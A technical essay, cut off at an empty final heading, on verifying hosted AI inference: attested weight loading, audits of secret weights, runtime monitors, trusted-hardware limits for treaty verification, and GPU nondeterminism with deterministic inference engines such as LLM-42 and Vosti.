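### Following the weights from the file to the model

A model's weights are usually too large to include in the launch measurement, and the server reads them from a disk that the host operator supplies. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models from confidential virtual machines, describes its solution, Modelwrap. Modelwrap puts both the expected hash of the weights and the code that enforces it in the virtual machine's measured software.

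Modelwrap packs the weights into a read-only disk image, divides the image into 4-kilobyte blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them. It passes the root hash to dm-verity through the boot options, which the launch measurement covers. If the host operator has changed even one bit of a block, vLLM receives a read error instead of the data. vLLM needs no changes.

The tree is small because each hash is 32 bytes, or 0.78% of a block, and 128 hashes fit in one block of the level above. Four levels are enough for the 554-gigabyte version of Kimi K2. Building that image took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. When nothing was already in memory, verification made loading take about 80% longer, but the server typically loads the weights only once. These figures come from the company's own benchmarks.

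For a public model, a client can download the same version of the weights from Hugging Face, build the image and compare the root hash. A model provider with private weights can build the image itself. It can also encrypt the image and release the decryption key only after the virtual machine passes attestation. Tinfoil prefers this approach to checking a signature once after download, because a malicious hypervisor could alter the disk after the check.

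Experiments by Li and colleagues show how much that interval matters. Their program read a weights file into memory and checked its hash. In one version, the inference software then reopened the file by its path. When the researchers replaced the file between the two steps, all 180 outputs changed even though the hash check had passed. In the other version, the program gave the inference software the same bytes it had just checked, and replacing the file changed none of the 180 outputs.

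Passing on the checked bytes made no difference when the weights were in a read-only image that the service couldn't modify. All 144 pairs of outputs agreed, whichever way the software loaded the file. Modelwrap achieves a similar result on a disk that the host can modify, because dm-verity checks the data every time the server reads it. So a model provider can keep loading the weights by path if the disk enforces the hash. Otherwise, the program has to pass on the checked bytes.

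A server could load the correct LoRA adapter but not use it, for example by multiplying its contribution by zero. Li and colleagues tested for this by running the same 48 requests three times, with the adapter on, off and scaled to zero. The outputs were identical with the adapter off and scaled to zero, and always different with it on. This is good evidence that the adapter was active in their service. However, the model had only 0.6 billion parameters, and it ran on a CPU, so the tests didn't cover the transfer of data from protected memory to a GPU.

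The disk check ends at that step, as Tinfoil notes. The GPU's confidential mode can block the host's access, but a fault or an attacker inside the virtual machine could still alter the weights, and a server option could make vLLM quantise them. The measurement therefore has to include the server options as well as the files.

Gloria Z thinks incomplete measurements are perhaps the most likely way for such a design to fail, citing an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service by the security firm Trail of Bits. The auditors emphasised feature flags, environment variables and command-line arguments that can change what a program does. Setting an environment variable is also enough to load an NVBit tool. According to Gloria Z, Tinfoil reduces this gap with a configuration file that the boot options commit to and a program that runs first during boot and enforces that file.

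### When the weights are secret

A model provider can hash its own weights to get a reference value, but a client of a proprietary model has to take the provider's word for what the hash represents. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) observes that the client learns only that something with this digest is running. If the digest matches last week's, the client can tell that the provider hasn't swapped the weights since then, but not that they belong to the advertised model or have any particular quality.

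Imamura proposes running a test on the secret artefact S inside a protected environment. The testing program is public, so anyone can calculate its launch measurement. The program runs the agreed test on S and produces a record containing H(S), the test's settings and the result. The hardware then signs a hash of this record. The client later compares H(S) in the record with the digest reported by the running service. If they match, the result applies to what is running, and the client has learned nothing else about S.

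For weights, the test could be a benchmark of how well the model resists prompt injection (instructions hidden in its input). The test would run in a confidential virtual machine with a protected GPU. At deployment, a measured open-source server would hash the weights it had loaded and put the digest in its attestation. Imamura only sketches this case. The prototype runs a security scanner on a Python script inside SGX, which shows that a test result can be signed but not that a language model can be audited.

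A provider could also run many tests and show clients only the favourable results. Imamura therefore advises clients to specify the tests they require. Even then, a good score on a public benchmark may mean little if the provider tuned the model for it.

### Connecting an output to the operation that wrote it

Even if all these measures succeed, the reply can come from the wrong part of the program. Suppose a router chooses between a large model and a small one in the same virtual machine. The launch measurement is the same whichever model answers. A memory error could also let one model's code overwrite the other's output, because the hardware protects the virtual machine as a unit and doesn't separate the programs inside it.

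EVOLVE, a system by Chantasantitam and colleagues that checks rules while a program runs, divides the memory of a TDX virtual machine into separate sections for each model, the input, the output and the record of violations. The developers' compiler adds calls to EVOLVE's monitor, which is part of the virtual machine's firmware. The monitor checks every indirect call, whose destination the program computes as it runs, and every memory write except those to a function's own local variables, which are kept in a separate area.

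When a client requests the large model, the monitor stores the input and marks the large model's section as authorised. Each time the program tries to write to memory, the monitor uses the call's return address to identify which section's code made the attempt. If code from the small model tries to write to the output area, the monitor blocks the write and clears one of the four flags in the signed report. The models may share a library of mathematical functions, so the monitor assigns that library to the authorised model until the request ends.

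The evidence is stronger on which code wrote the output than on whether the output is correct. A bug in the large model's own code could produce a wrong answer while every flag still equaled one. The monitor doesn't check for writes to the model's weights, so something else, such as read-only memory, has to protect them. EVOLVE also depends on processor and compiler features that protect return addresses and restrict indirect calls. Chantasantitam and colleagues formally verified the functions that make the monitor's security decisions, but not the whole monitor.

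The average request times given earlier, 1.07 times the normal figure for decision trees and 2.13 times for small neural networks, include a fixed time for producing the hardware report, so they understate the slowdown of the model itself. Excluding that time, the neural networks took between 1.19 and 6.95 times as long. Each monitored write adds about half a microsecond regardless of the model, so the slowdown was greatest for networks that did little arithmetic between writes. The largest increase for any request was still under two milliseconds because the models were tiny, with the biggest occupying 29 megabytes.

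A larger model that does more arithmetic per write might slow down less, but EVOLVE works only on CPUs. Its monitor can't detect GPU writes, and it supports only programs that run directly on the virtual machine's firmware, while NVIDIA's driver needs an operating-system kernel. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest llama.cpp, which can run language models on a CPU, as a next step. For a model served on GPUs, a verifier can currently use attestation to check the software that launched the computation, but needs other evidence that a particular output came from the intended weights.

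### The dispute over trusted hardware

Pattern Labs and Anthropic support confidential inference mainly for its secrecy. A model's owner could deploy its weights on another company's cloud without letting that company read them, and clients could send prompts that neither company could read. The owner stores the weights encrypted, and a key server releases the decryption key only to a virtual machine that passes attestation. This also provides a check on what runs, because unapproved software never receives the key. Their paper cites a RAND report that strongly recommends hardware for confidential inference, when available, for the top two of its five security levels for model weights.

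Under the paper's conditions, every party must be able to inspect the source code inside the boundary. They must also know that the running program came from that code, because whoever builds it could add a way to leak the weights or the prompts. One solution is reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the source and obtain the same file. For the key server, a cloud company's own key service is convenient, but an attacker who took over the model owner's account could edit the service's policy and decrypt the weights. A server that the owner runs avoids this risk but is harder to build securely.

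Gloria Z, who wrote about these systems as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but doesn't speak for it, also sees promise in them. Customers already pay for private inference, so companies have a commercial reason to build attestation, and auditors could use the same mechanism. The doubts concern a stronger opponent, a state that owns the machines and wants to secretly break an agreement it signed to restrict AI.

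Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that hardware is hard to audit. A quote is only as trustworthy as its signing key, and a few companies, such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, create or certify those keys. Anyone who could obtain or certify a key could sign a report for any measurement without running the software. A state might have influence over a manufacturer in its territory, and outsiders can't inspect most chip designs or factories. Projects such as OpenTitan publish the designs of security chips, but manufacturing is still hard to inspect.

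Physical and side-channel attacks have also broken hardware of this kind, so Imamura advises against letting anyone with a motive to cheat host the machines that issue audit certificates. A verifier of hosted inference can't follow that advice, because the operator it distrusts hosts the machines.

Undeclared work would be a problem even with perfect hardware. Each confidential virtual machine attests only to itself, so a host could run an approved one for the auditors and start another for a forbidden purpose. Gloria Z gives a rough example with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. Diverting 1% of that capacity would give the owner 10^17 operations per second, enough to reach 10^24 operations, a threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in 10 million seconds, or just under four months.

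The two positions differ mainly over who the opponent is. A commercial cloud company that wanted to save money by quantising a customer's model would have to forge a manufacturer's signature, defeat the processor's protection or find a gap in the measurement, and would risk its whole business if caught. Attestation is strong evidence that such a company has not altered the model, provided the measurement is complete. It is much weaker evidence when the opponent is a state with physical control of the machines and influence over their manufacturer.

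The evidence needed also depends on the claim being verified. A hidden second virtual machine doesn't change the replies that a model provider's customers receive, so the provider may not care about it. But an auditor who has to show that nothing else ran can't rely on attestations from the approved machines alone. Gloria Z suggests comparing the declared work with the data centre's power use and network traffic, and recomputing randomly chosen requests.

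## Why the same request produces different bits

Recomputing a request can expose a dishonest host only if an honest host's numbers match the verifier's. They often differ, even when both machines use the same weights, code and input, because computers round the result of almost every arithmetic operation and GPUs don't always carry out the operations in the same order.

### Rounding and the order of addition

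A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits and an exponent that sets their scale. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, but just above that only every other one. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives a number exactly halfway between two that the format can hold, and the standard rule for ties rounds it back down. The grouping of a sum therefore matters:

- (16777216 + 1) + 1 = 16777216
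- 16777216 + (1 + 1) = 16777218

Language models usually compute in BF16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits, which loses small terms much sooner than 32-bit arithmetic does. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. If the two small numbers come first, BF16 rounds the total to 1.0078. If 1 comes before 0.0027, rounding removes each small number separately and the total stays at 1. In 32-bit arithmetic both orders give the same result.

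### How a GPU adds up a matrix product

Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many products, 4,096 of them if the layer has 4,096 inputs. The order in which the GPU adds them, called the reduction order, depends on both the chip and the software.

The smallest groups go to the tensor cores, circuits designed for matrix multiplication. According to Cankaya, a tensor core on an A100 GPU working in BF16 adds eight products to the running total in one step. A single instruction chains two such steps. In each step, the tensor core lines up all the terms with the largest and cuts off the digits outside a fixed-width window. Software can't change the order of addition within an instruction, so that order is the same every time on that type of chip, but other GPU generations may group the terms differently.

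Software decides the order above that level. It usually divides the result into tiles and gives each tile to one of the GPU's processing cores, which adds all 4,096 products for each entry in the tile. That leaves cores idle when the batch is small. With the tiles of 64 rows and 128 columns described earlier, a decoding pass for 40 requests has only 32 tiles for an H100's 132 cores. A library might then divide each sum into four parts, so that 128 cores can work at once, and add the four subtotals at the end. Programmers call this split-K. A pass for 200 requests already has 128 tiles, so the library has little reason to split the sums. Whether a request's sums are split could therefore depend on how busy the server is.

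The order of addition can change a floating-point sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 16777216 + 1 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 16777216. If one core adds the first two terms and another adds the last two, the subtotals are 16777216 and 2, and the result is 16777218. The exact answer is 16777219.

Cankaya found no obvious pattern in how cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library for matrix multiplication, chooses a GPU kernel based on the shapes of the arrays. Other tools time several candidates and keep the fastest. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Cooper, Jeong and colleagues ran such a search on three types of GPU. It chose the same configuration on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the choice for 1 of the 9 shapes, because some candidates were almost equally fast.

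Attention, the step that relates each token to earlier text, sums over tokens, so its output bits can also depend on whether the server processes a prompt in one piece or reuses part of an earlier computation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example in which the GPU processes tokens in blocks of 32 and handles cached tokens separately from new ones. With 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens are new, it needs only four blocks, and the reduction order changes.

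### From the last bit to a different reply

The GPU usually keeps a running total in 32 bits and rounds it to BF16 when it writes the result to memory. This rounding hides most small differences. But if two totals lie on either side of a rounding boundary, they round to values a full BF16 step apart, or 0.4% to 0.8% of their size. The next layer takes the altered number as input, and by the last layer many tokens' scores may have shifted slightly.

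Under greedy decoding, such a shift changes the reply only if the top two tokens are close in probability. In one case that Yuan and colleagues recorded, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between the two tokens' logits had shrunk from about 0.125 to almost nothing. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a change in the last bit of one of them would explain the difference. The server feeds the chosen token back into the model, so every later token may differ too.

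Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the top two scores at 2.6 million positions in generated text. The gap was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions and below 0.001 at about one in 10,000. Moving to another type of GPU changed the gap by a median of 0.063 in BF16.

Cooper and colleagues estimate the chance p that a token flips as half the probability that the gap is smaller than the change, since only a change in one direction favours the runner-up. The chance that a reply of L tokens diverges somewhere is then 1 − (1 − p)^L. For small gaps, the probability of a gap below x is roughly 0.1x, so the median change of 0.063 gives a p of about ½ × 0.1 × 0.063, or 0.3%. At that rate, about a quarter of 100-token replies and more than three-quarters of 500-token replies would diverge. This calculation is rough because it uses only the median change. Their estimates from the full distributions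 were typically about 1.5 times the rates they measured.

### Three effects with one name

Engineers use "nondeterminism" for several effects that a verifier has to handle differently. One is run-to-run variation, in which the same program gives different bits when it runs again with the same inputs on the same machine. The usual cause is atomic addition. Suppose 100 cores each add one number to a shared total. Atomic addition guarantees that every number is counted, but the cores add their numbers in whatever order they finish. That order depends on memory delays, cache contents and the chip's temperature. Some split-K programs combine their subtotals this way, while others add them in a fixed order, usually with little loss of speed.

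Even when a request's result depends on batch size, the server would produce the same bits if the same requests arrived together again and it grouped them in the same way. Most matrix libraries lack batch invariance, the property that a request's result doesn't depend on how many others share the pass. PyTorch's documentation page *Numerical accuracy* (2021) warns that the first item of a batched matrix product may not be bitwise identical to the product computed for that item alone. With a method called stream-K, the result can also depend on the request's position in the batch.

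Results can also change with the hardware or the software version. In cuBLAS documentation quoted in the developer-forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, NVIDIA guarantees the same bits on every run only within one version of the toolkit and on GPUs with the same architecture and number of cores. NVIDIA also warns that a different architecture, number of threads or memory layout may change the bits even when the function and its inputs are the same. Some of this variation comes from functions such as the exponential rather than from addition. GPUs approximate these functions with built-in tables, and Cankaya found that the results can be up to two units in the last place from the correctly rounded value.

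For parallel sums, NVIDIA distinguishes between run-to-run and GPU-to-GPU determinism. Run-to-run determinism gives the same value every time on one GPU, but a different GPU may give another value. A promise of "deterministic" results may therefore rule out differences between runs but not between GPUs.

### Thread timing or server load

One common explanation combines rounding with concurrency. Thousands of GPU threads run at once and finish in varying order, so the order of addition varies too, and with it the rounding. Yuan and colleagues wrote that parallel threads can yield different results depending on execution order, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes them as an example of this hypothesis.

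Thinking Machines Lab accepts that concurrency can have this effect but argues that it doesn't explain variation in language-model inference. A typical forward pass, in which the model processes its input once, contains no atomic additions, so thread timing can't change the sums. In one test, the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. It then multiplied a single row by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results for that row differed by as much as 1,669.25. The inputs exaggerate the difference, because products as large as a million mostly cancel one another, but each calculation gave the same answer when repeated.

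On this account, the variation comes from the server's load. Traffic determines how many requests share each forward pass, and that number affects the reduction order. A client can't observe any of this, so the results look random to it, even though the server may be deterministic given all the requests it receives. Replacing GPUs with CPUs or TPUs would not remove this cause.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. The 1,000-token replies included 80 distinct versions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company repeated the experiment with batch-invariant GPU kernels, all 1,000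 replies were identical.

The last result fits the load explanation, but it doesn't rule out thread timing. The new GPU kernels use a fixed reduction order, which would have removed the effect of load and also any atomic additions whose order depends on thread timing. The argument therefore depends on the evidence that the original forward pass had no atomic additions.

The developers of SGLang, another inference engine, adopted the diagnosis within weeks. In *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), LMSYS also calls varying batch size the largest source of nondeterminism. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, still give the older explanation, attributing the variation to processes running concurrently on the GPU.

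### Unmodified engines under fixed conditions

A better way to separate the two explanations is to hold the batch size constant without modifying the inference engine. Cankaya did this with vLLM and Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, without turning on any settings that force deterministic results. The tests ran on rented NVIDIA GPUs, mostly with prompts of about 10,000 tokens. Cankaya compared log probabilities and, in Transformers, some of the model's internal vectors. During decoding, every run received the same tokens, so that a different token chosen early in one run couldn't affect later comparisons.

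Repeated runs matched bit for bit when Cankaya fixed these conditions:

- the GPU model
- the software versions, including the implementation of attention
- the quantisation format and its GPU kernel
- the degree of tensor parallelism
- the batch size

Tensor parallelism splits each matrix multiplication among several GPUs, which can change how the sums are grouped. Pipeline parallelism, which gives whole layers to different GPUs, made no difference.

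Individual cards of the same GPU model gave the same results, so manufacturing differences didn't matter. Cankaya also ran Qwen2.5-7B ten times on each of seven GPU products, and each product gave identical results every time. Two versions of the A100 matched each other, as did two versions of the H100 and the H200. The A100 and the A40 gave different results, although NVIDIA sells both as Ampere GPUs, so a verifier needs to know more than the GPU's generation.

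On an A100, updating the CUDA software from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing, but the model's internal vectors differed by 1% to 5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1. Cankaya attributes the difference to changes in the available GPU kernels, which are listed in the release notes for the intervening version.

Adding requests to a batch often changed the first request's results, but some batch sizes gave the same bits, as batches of four and five sometimes did during decoding. During prefill, the differences disappeared for prompts above about 4,000 tokens. Cankaya attributes this to the library using the same GPU kernels once the matrices are large enough.

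The content of neighbouring requests had no effect in these tests, but their lengths can still matter if the server combines prefill and decoding in one pass, because the number of tokens then affects the shapes of the arrays. Content might also matter in mixture-of-experts models, where it determines which subnetworks the neighbours' tokens go to, and so how many tokens each subnetwork processes. Cankaya found identical log probabilities across repeated runs of three such models, with contexts of about 120,000 tokens, but repeating a run with the same neighbours would not reveal this effect.

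True run-to-run variation appeared only in some models with integer weights. The GPU must convert these weights back to floating-point numbers, a step called dequantisation. Cankaya tested Qwen3-8B with two common quantisation methods, AWQ and GPTQ. AWQ gave identical bits each time, and so did GPTQ with vLLM's Marlin GPU kernel. When Cankaya turned Marlin off, vLLM used an older kernel called exllama, and repeated runs diverged. The exllama source code uses atomic additions to combine partial results. Cankaya traced the variation in Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with 4-bit integer weights, to dequantisation as well.

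These tests strongly support the batch-size diagnosis for the two engines on NVIDIA hardware, but they also show that a forward pass can contain atomic additions. A model provider can't assume its deployment is repeatable without checking which GPU kernels it uses, because a single configuration setting may introduce the variation.

### Effects on accuracy and token probabilities

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. Accuracy varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on the 30 competition problems of AIME'24. In BF16, the standard deviation across the configurations was 9.15 percentage points. With 12 results, a standard deviation that large means the best and worst accuracies were at least 17 points apart, although the abstract describes the variation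 as up to 9%.

Across the 500 problems in MATH500, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. But more than 90% of its individual answers diverged somewhere, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. Reply lengths also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens on AIME'24. The two models without extended reasoning were steadier, but they also had fewer opportunities to diverge, because Yuan and colleagues limited those models' replies to 2,048 tokens and allowed the reasoning models 32,768.

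Averaging over many sampled replies makes the accuracy figures more stable. At temperature 0.7, with 64 runs per configuration, the reasoning model's AIME'24 score had a standard deviation of 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in 32-bit arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues attribute the higher 32-bit figure to the small dataset and random sampling, and random sampling may also account for most of the BF16 figure.

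Cooper and colleagues found comparable instability when they ran three models on four benchmarks with A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 31% and 100% of problems got different greedy replies on at least two of the GPU types. On a single type of GPU, batching the requests differently changed up to 25% of replies, even though the gap between the top two scores was bitwise identical at 95% to 99% of positions.

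In their experiments, some outputs also diverged because the prompts differed. The chat template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt, and when a set of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts diverged between GPUs that would otherwise have agreed. A verifier should therefore compare the input token IDs before looking for numerical causes.

Fu and colleagues measured how much token probabilities vary when the same question is run repeatedly. They ran randomly chosen exam questions 50 times each, in batches of 2 to 16 that included other questions. They tested four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei Ascend 910. For the ten most probable tokens at each position, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the runs, while roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was similar in size across models and types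 of GPU.

Most of the stable probabilities were close to 0. Those between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied much more, even though the underlying scores varied by similar amounts everywhere. The difference comes from converting scores to probabilities. With two candidate tokens, raising one score by 0.1 changes a probability of 50% to 52.5%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.1%. Numerical variation therefore has the most effect when several next tokens are plausible.

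Fu and colleagues found variation at a fixed batch size when only the neighbouring questions changed, which is compatible with Cankaya's measurements. Those questions presumably had different lengths, which can alter the shapes of the arrays, and some replies may have finished earlier, leaving fewer still running. The variation could therefore occur with a fixed reduction order for each shape, without a race between threads.

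### What the variation does to a hash

As 32-bit floats, 16777216 and 16777218 differ only in their last bit, but their SHA-256 hashes are unrelated. If an honest server handled one more request than the verifier assumed, its value digest may fail to match, and the verifier can't distinguish that mismatch from one caused by a substituted model. Cankaya points out that this gives a dishonest operator plausible deniability, since it can blame any mismatch on GPU noise.

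Hashing the reply's text instead of the model's numbers would hide differences too small to change a token. In the Feynman experiment, a hash of the first 102 tokens would have matched every time. But a quantised model might produce the same short passage, so the match would be weaker evidence of which weights ran. Longer replies would still cause false alarms. If the verifier had used the most common 1,000-token reply as its reference, 922 of the 1,000 replies from the genuine model would have failed.

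## Inference engines built to produce identical bits

If an inference engine adds up each request's terms in the same order at every batch size, an honest server's value digest no longer depends on how busy the server was. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab released GPU kernels with this property and a demonstration of Qwen3-8B running deterministically under vLLM (Willison, 2025). Within a year, vLLM and SGLang had deterministic modes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also describes batch-invariant GPU kernels that DeepSeek wrote for its V4 models.

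### Fixing the order of addition

Thinking Machines Lab replaced the GPU kernels that sum many terms. According to LMSYS, these include the kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

Normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard size. The usual form, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries, which requires adding up the squares. A batch-invariant version gives each token's vector to a single GPU core, which always adds the squares in the same order. If the batch has only a few tokens, most of the cores stay idle. A library optimised only for speed could split each vector among several cores when the batch is small, but the order of addition would then change with the batch size.

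Batch-invariant matrix multiplication uses the same tile size and the same rule for splitting sums, however many rows the batch has. The simplest rule is never to split, which again leaves cores idle when the batch is small.

Attention is harder because it sums over the earlier text, which grows with every token. A server that is continuing two long conversations can't keep its cores busy unless it cuts each conversation into pieces. If the number of pieces depends on how many requests are waiting, so do the output bits. An engine can avoid this by treating each conversation as one piece or by fixing the size of the pieces. At 256 tokens per piece, for example, 1,000 tokens always make four pieces. The engine also has to treat cached and new tokens alike, for instance by writing the new keys and values into the cache before attention reads the cache.

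DeepSeek wrote two GPU kernels for decoding. The main one gives each conversation to one core. With this kernel alone, a GPU with 132 cores and 140 conversations would work on 132 of them at once and then on the last eight, leaving most of its cores idle. For the last, partly filled round, the second kernel spreads each conversation over several cores but adds the terms in the same order, so the two kernels produce identical bits. For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library and mostly stopped splitting sums.

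A deterministic engine must also add results from different GPUs in a fixed order and make sampling repeatable. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that the ring method, a common way to combine results from several GPUs, adds them in an order that depends on a token's position in the batch. Other methods avoid this, though some need more communication. SGLang makes sampling repeatable by computing random noise from a seeded hash function, adding it to the scores and picking the token with the highest total, so the same scores and seed always give the same token.

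### The cost in speed

The published reductions in server throughput range from negligible to more than half. Some of these figures come from the developers of the GPU kernels, and others come from researchers, such as Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) in *Vosti*, who were comparing rival engines with their own.

| What ran | Who measured it | GPU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with Thinking Machines Lab's GPU kernels | Thinking Machines Lab (the developer), September 2025 | Not given | 42 seconds for a task that took 26 on default vLLM |
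| Thinking Machines Lab's matrix multiplication | Gond and colleagues, January 2026 | H100 | At most 194 trillion operations per second, against 527 for cuBLAS |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Gond and colleagues, January 2026 | H100 | Throughput 24% to 36% lower |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Qin and colleagues, September 2026 | H200 | Sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as long as with Vosti, which was itself slower than default vLLM |
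| DeepSeek-V4's attention during decoding | DeepSeek (the developer), June 2026 | Not given | "Negligible" |

The timing from Thinking Machines Lab comes from a summary on OpenAI's developer forum. DeepSeek also claims that its matrix multiplication matches or beats the split version in most major scenarios, but gives no figures.

Estimates of the slowdown for the same code can differ widely. Cooper and colleagues cite a figure of about 20% that Thinking Machines Lab reported for matrix multiplication, while Gond and colleagues' peak figures imply 63%. Gond and colleagues attribute their slowdown partly to the missing split and partly to newer hardware features that cuBLAS uses and the batch-invariant code doesn't. Developers can reduce the second part with more engineering.

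The fixed order itself may slow inference only slightly. Cooper and colleagues wrote GPU kernels that split each sum based only on its length, then measured how much speed they could gain by choosing the best configuration for each batch size. On the A100 and H100, the gain was 5% to 25% for batches of up to 16 rows and 2% to 9% for batches of 32. On the L40S, it was within measurement noise. They used 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores, so the percentages may differ for ordinary serving.

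A request for deterministic output can also slow down the other requests in its batch. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, SGLang produced 845 tokens per second for ten ordinary requests and 931 for eleven. When one of the eleven needed a deterministic reply, the whole batch had to use the batch-invariant GPU kernels, and throughput fell to 415 tokens per second.

### LLM-42: decode fast, then check

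Gond and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, designed LLM-42 so that determinism adds overhead only to the requests that need it. They observe that most ordinary GPU kernels use the same reduction order for every row of a batch and change it only when the batch's shape changes. An engine can therefore get repeatable results from these kernels by always running them on the same number of tokens. It can keep that number constant by filling unused places with dummy tokens, which is called padding. *CoRun* (2026) presents padding as a simple and efficient way to make inference deterministic.

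LLM-42 uses a fixed shape only in a separate checking pass. With a window of four tokens, it works as follows:

1. The engine processes the prompt without batching it arbitrarily with others, which makes the first token of the reply repeatable.
2. It decodes three more tokens, a, b and c, in ordinary batches with whatever other requests are present.
3. The checking pass runs the first token and the three candidates through the model together, in a fixed shape. This gives four tokens of its own, one for each position after the first.
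4. If its first three tokens are a, b and c, the engine releases them to the client along with the fourth. If the checking pass gives d in place of b, the engine keeps a, releases d and discards everything after it.
5. The engine replaces the cached keys and values from the fast passes with those from the checking pass, because they may differ in their last bits even where the tokens agree.

Each checking pass adds at least one token to the reply, so a request can't get stuck. The pass is efficient because, as in prefill, the GPU processes many tokens together. A longer window is more efficient still but wastes more work when a mismatch occurs. LLM-42 recomputed 6.8% of tokens with a window of 32 and 46.4% with a window of 256. It therefore checks short windows from several requests at once, for example 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

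In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, slightly below the ordinary engine's 931. When every request had to be deterministic, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight offline workloads and 6% slower on the other. All these tests used one model with 8 billion parameters. The prototype briefly pauses every request during a check, and it can't reuse a cached prompt for a later request or a later turn of the same conversation.

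Selective determinism suits debugging better than verification. The client asks for it with a flag on the request, so a host would know which requests a verifier could check and could use a model that needs less compute for the rest. To prevent this, the client would have to flag every request and accept the full overhead. The digest would also have to cover scores from the checking pass, since scores from the fast passes still vary with load. The checking pass itself isn't repeatable if a GPU kernel uses atomic additions. Gond and colleagues say that the kernels in a forward pass don't use them, but the exllama GPU kernel that Cankaya tested does.

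### Vosti: the scheduler and the cache

Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in chunks, reuse part of an earlier request's cache, or discard cached values and recompute them. Qin and colleagues at Duke University define determinism for the engine as a whole. They fix a configuration W, which includes the weights, the number formats and everything about the software and hardware that can affect the values. Each execution gives a request r a list of outputs, view(r), where every entry contains the exact bits of the scores and the token chosen. The engine is deterministic if, for any two requests r₁ and r₂ with the same prompt and initial sampling state, and in any two executions under W, one of the lists view(r₁) and view(r₂) is a prefix of the other. The lists may differ in length because one execution may have stopped earlier.

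The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang did not always meet this standard. Qin and colleagues compared complete sets of scores on an H200 while changing the batch, the size of the prompt chunks or the use of the cache. They also compared scores computed by decoding with scores computed by prefill at the same positions. The table shows how many pairs matched bit for bit. FA3 and Triton are implementations of attention.

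| Engine and attention | Model | Batch | Chunks | Prefill and decoding | Cache reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM batch-invariant, FA3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| SGLang deterministic, Triton | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, FA3 | Gemma 3 4B | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang deterministic, FA3 | Gemma 3 4B | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |

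For Gemma, even the batch test failed in about a third of cases. Some of Gemma's attention layers use only a window of recent text. In both engines, whether FA3 applies the window depends on a text-length limit for the whole batch, and this choice changes the tiling. A longer request in the same batch can therefore change the bits computed for another request. Qin and colleagues don't regard every mismatch as a bug, since the developers may never have promised this level of reproducibility.

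The comparison of prefill with decoding is especially relevant to a verifier, which can recompute a 500-token reply more efficiently by running the prompt and the finished reply through the model in one pass, as in prefill, instead of repeating 500 decoding passes. With SGLang's Triton attention, an honest host would fail this check almost every time.

Qin and colleagues' engine, called Vosti, selects its GPU kernels and their settings at start-up and never changes them in response to load. Before it reuses a cached block, it checks that the exact tokens match, because two different texts could share the short hash used to find the block. A proof of about 65,000 lines, checked by the program verifier Verus, covers the scheduler and the cache. The main result is that every stored key and value equals what the engine would get by computing the same text from an empty cache. Each step preserves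 this property, so it holds for the whole run.

Another program analyses the GPU kernels' source code. For each output, it compares two runs, such as one row in a large batch and the same row alone, and proves that both apply the same operations in the same order to equal inputs. The proofs assume that the compiler and the GPU behave correctly, that the link between the two proofs is right, and that certain attention values are finite. Qin and colleagues also tested the engine on seven Llama and Gemma models, and all 5,488 comparisons matched.

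During decoding, Vosti had 1.36 to 3.19 times the throughput of vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but it was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes. Its prefill was slower than both engines'. It runs on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, so it couldn't serve Kimi K2.

### ReproFuse: identical bits on different GPUs

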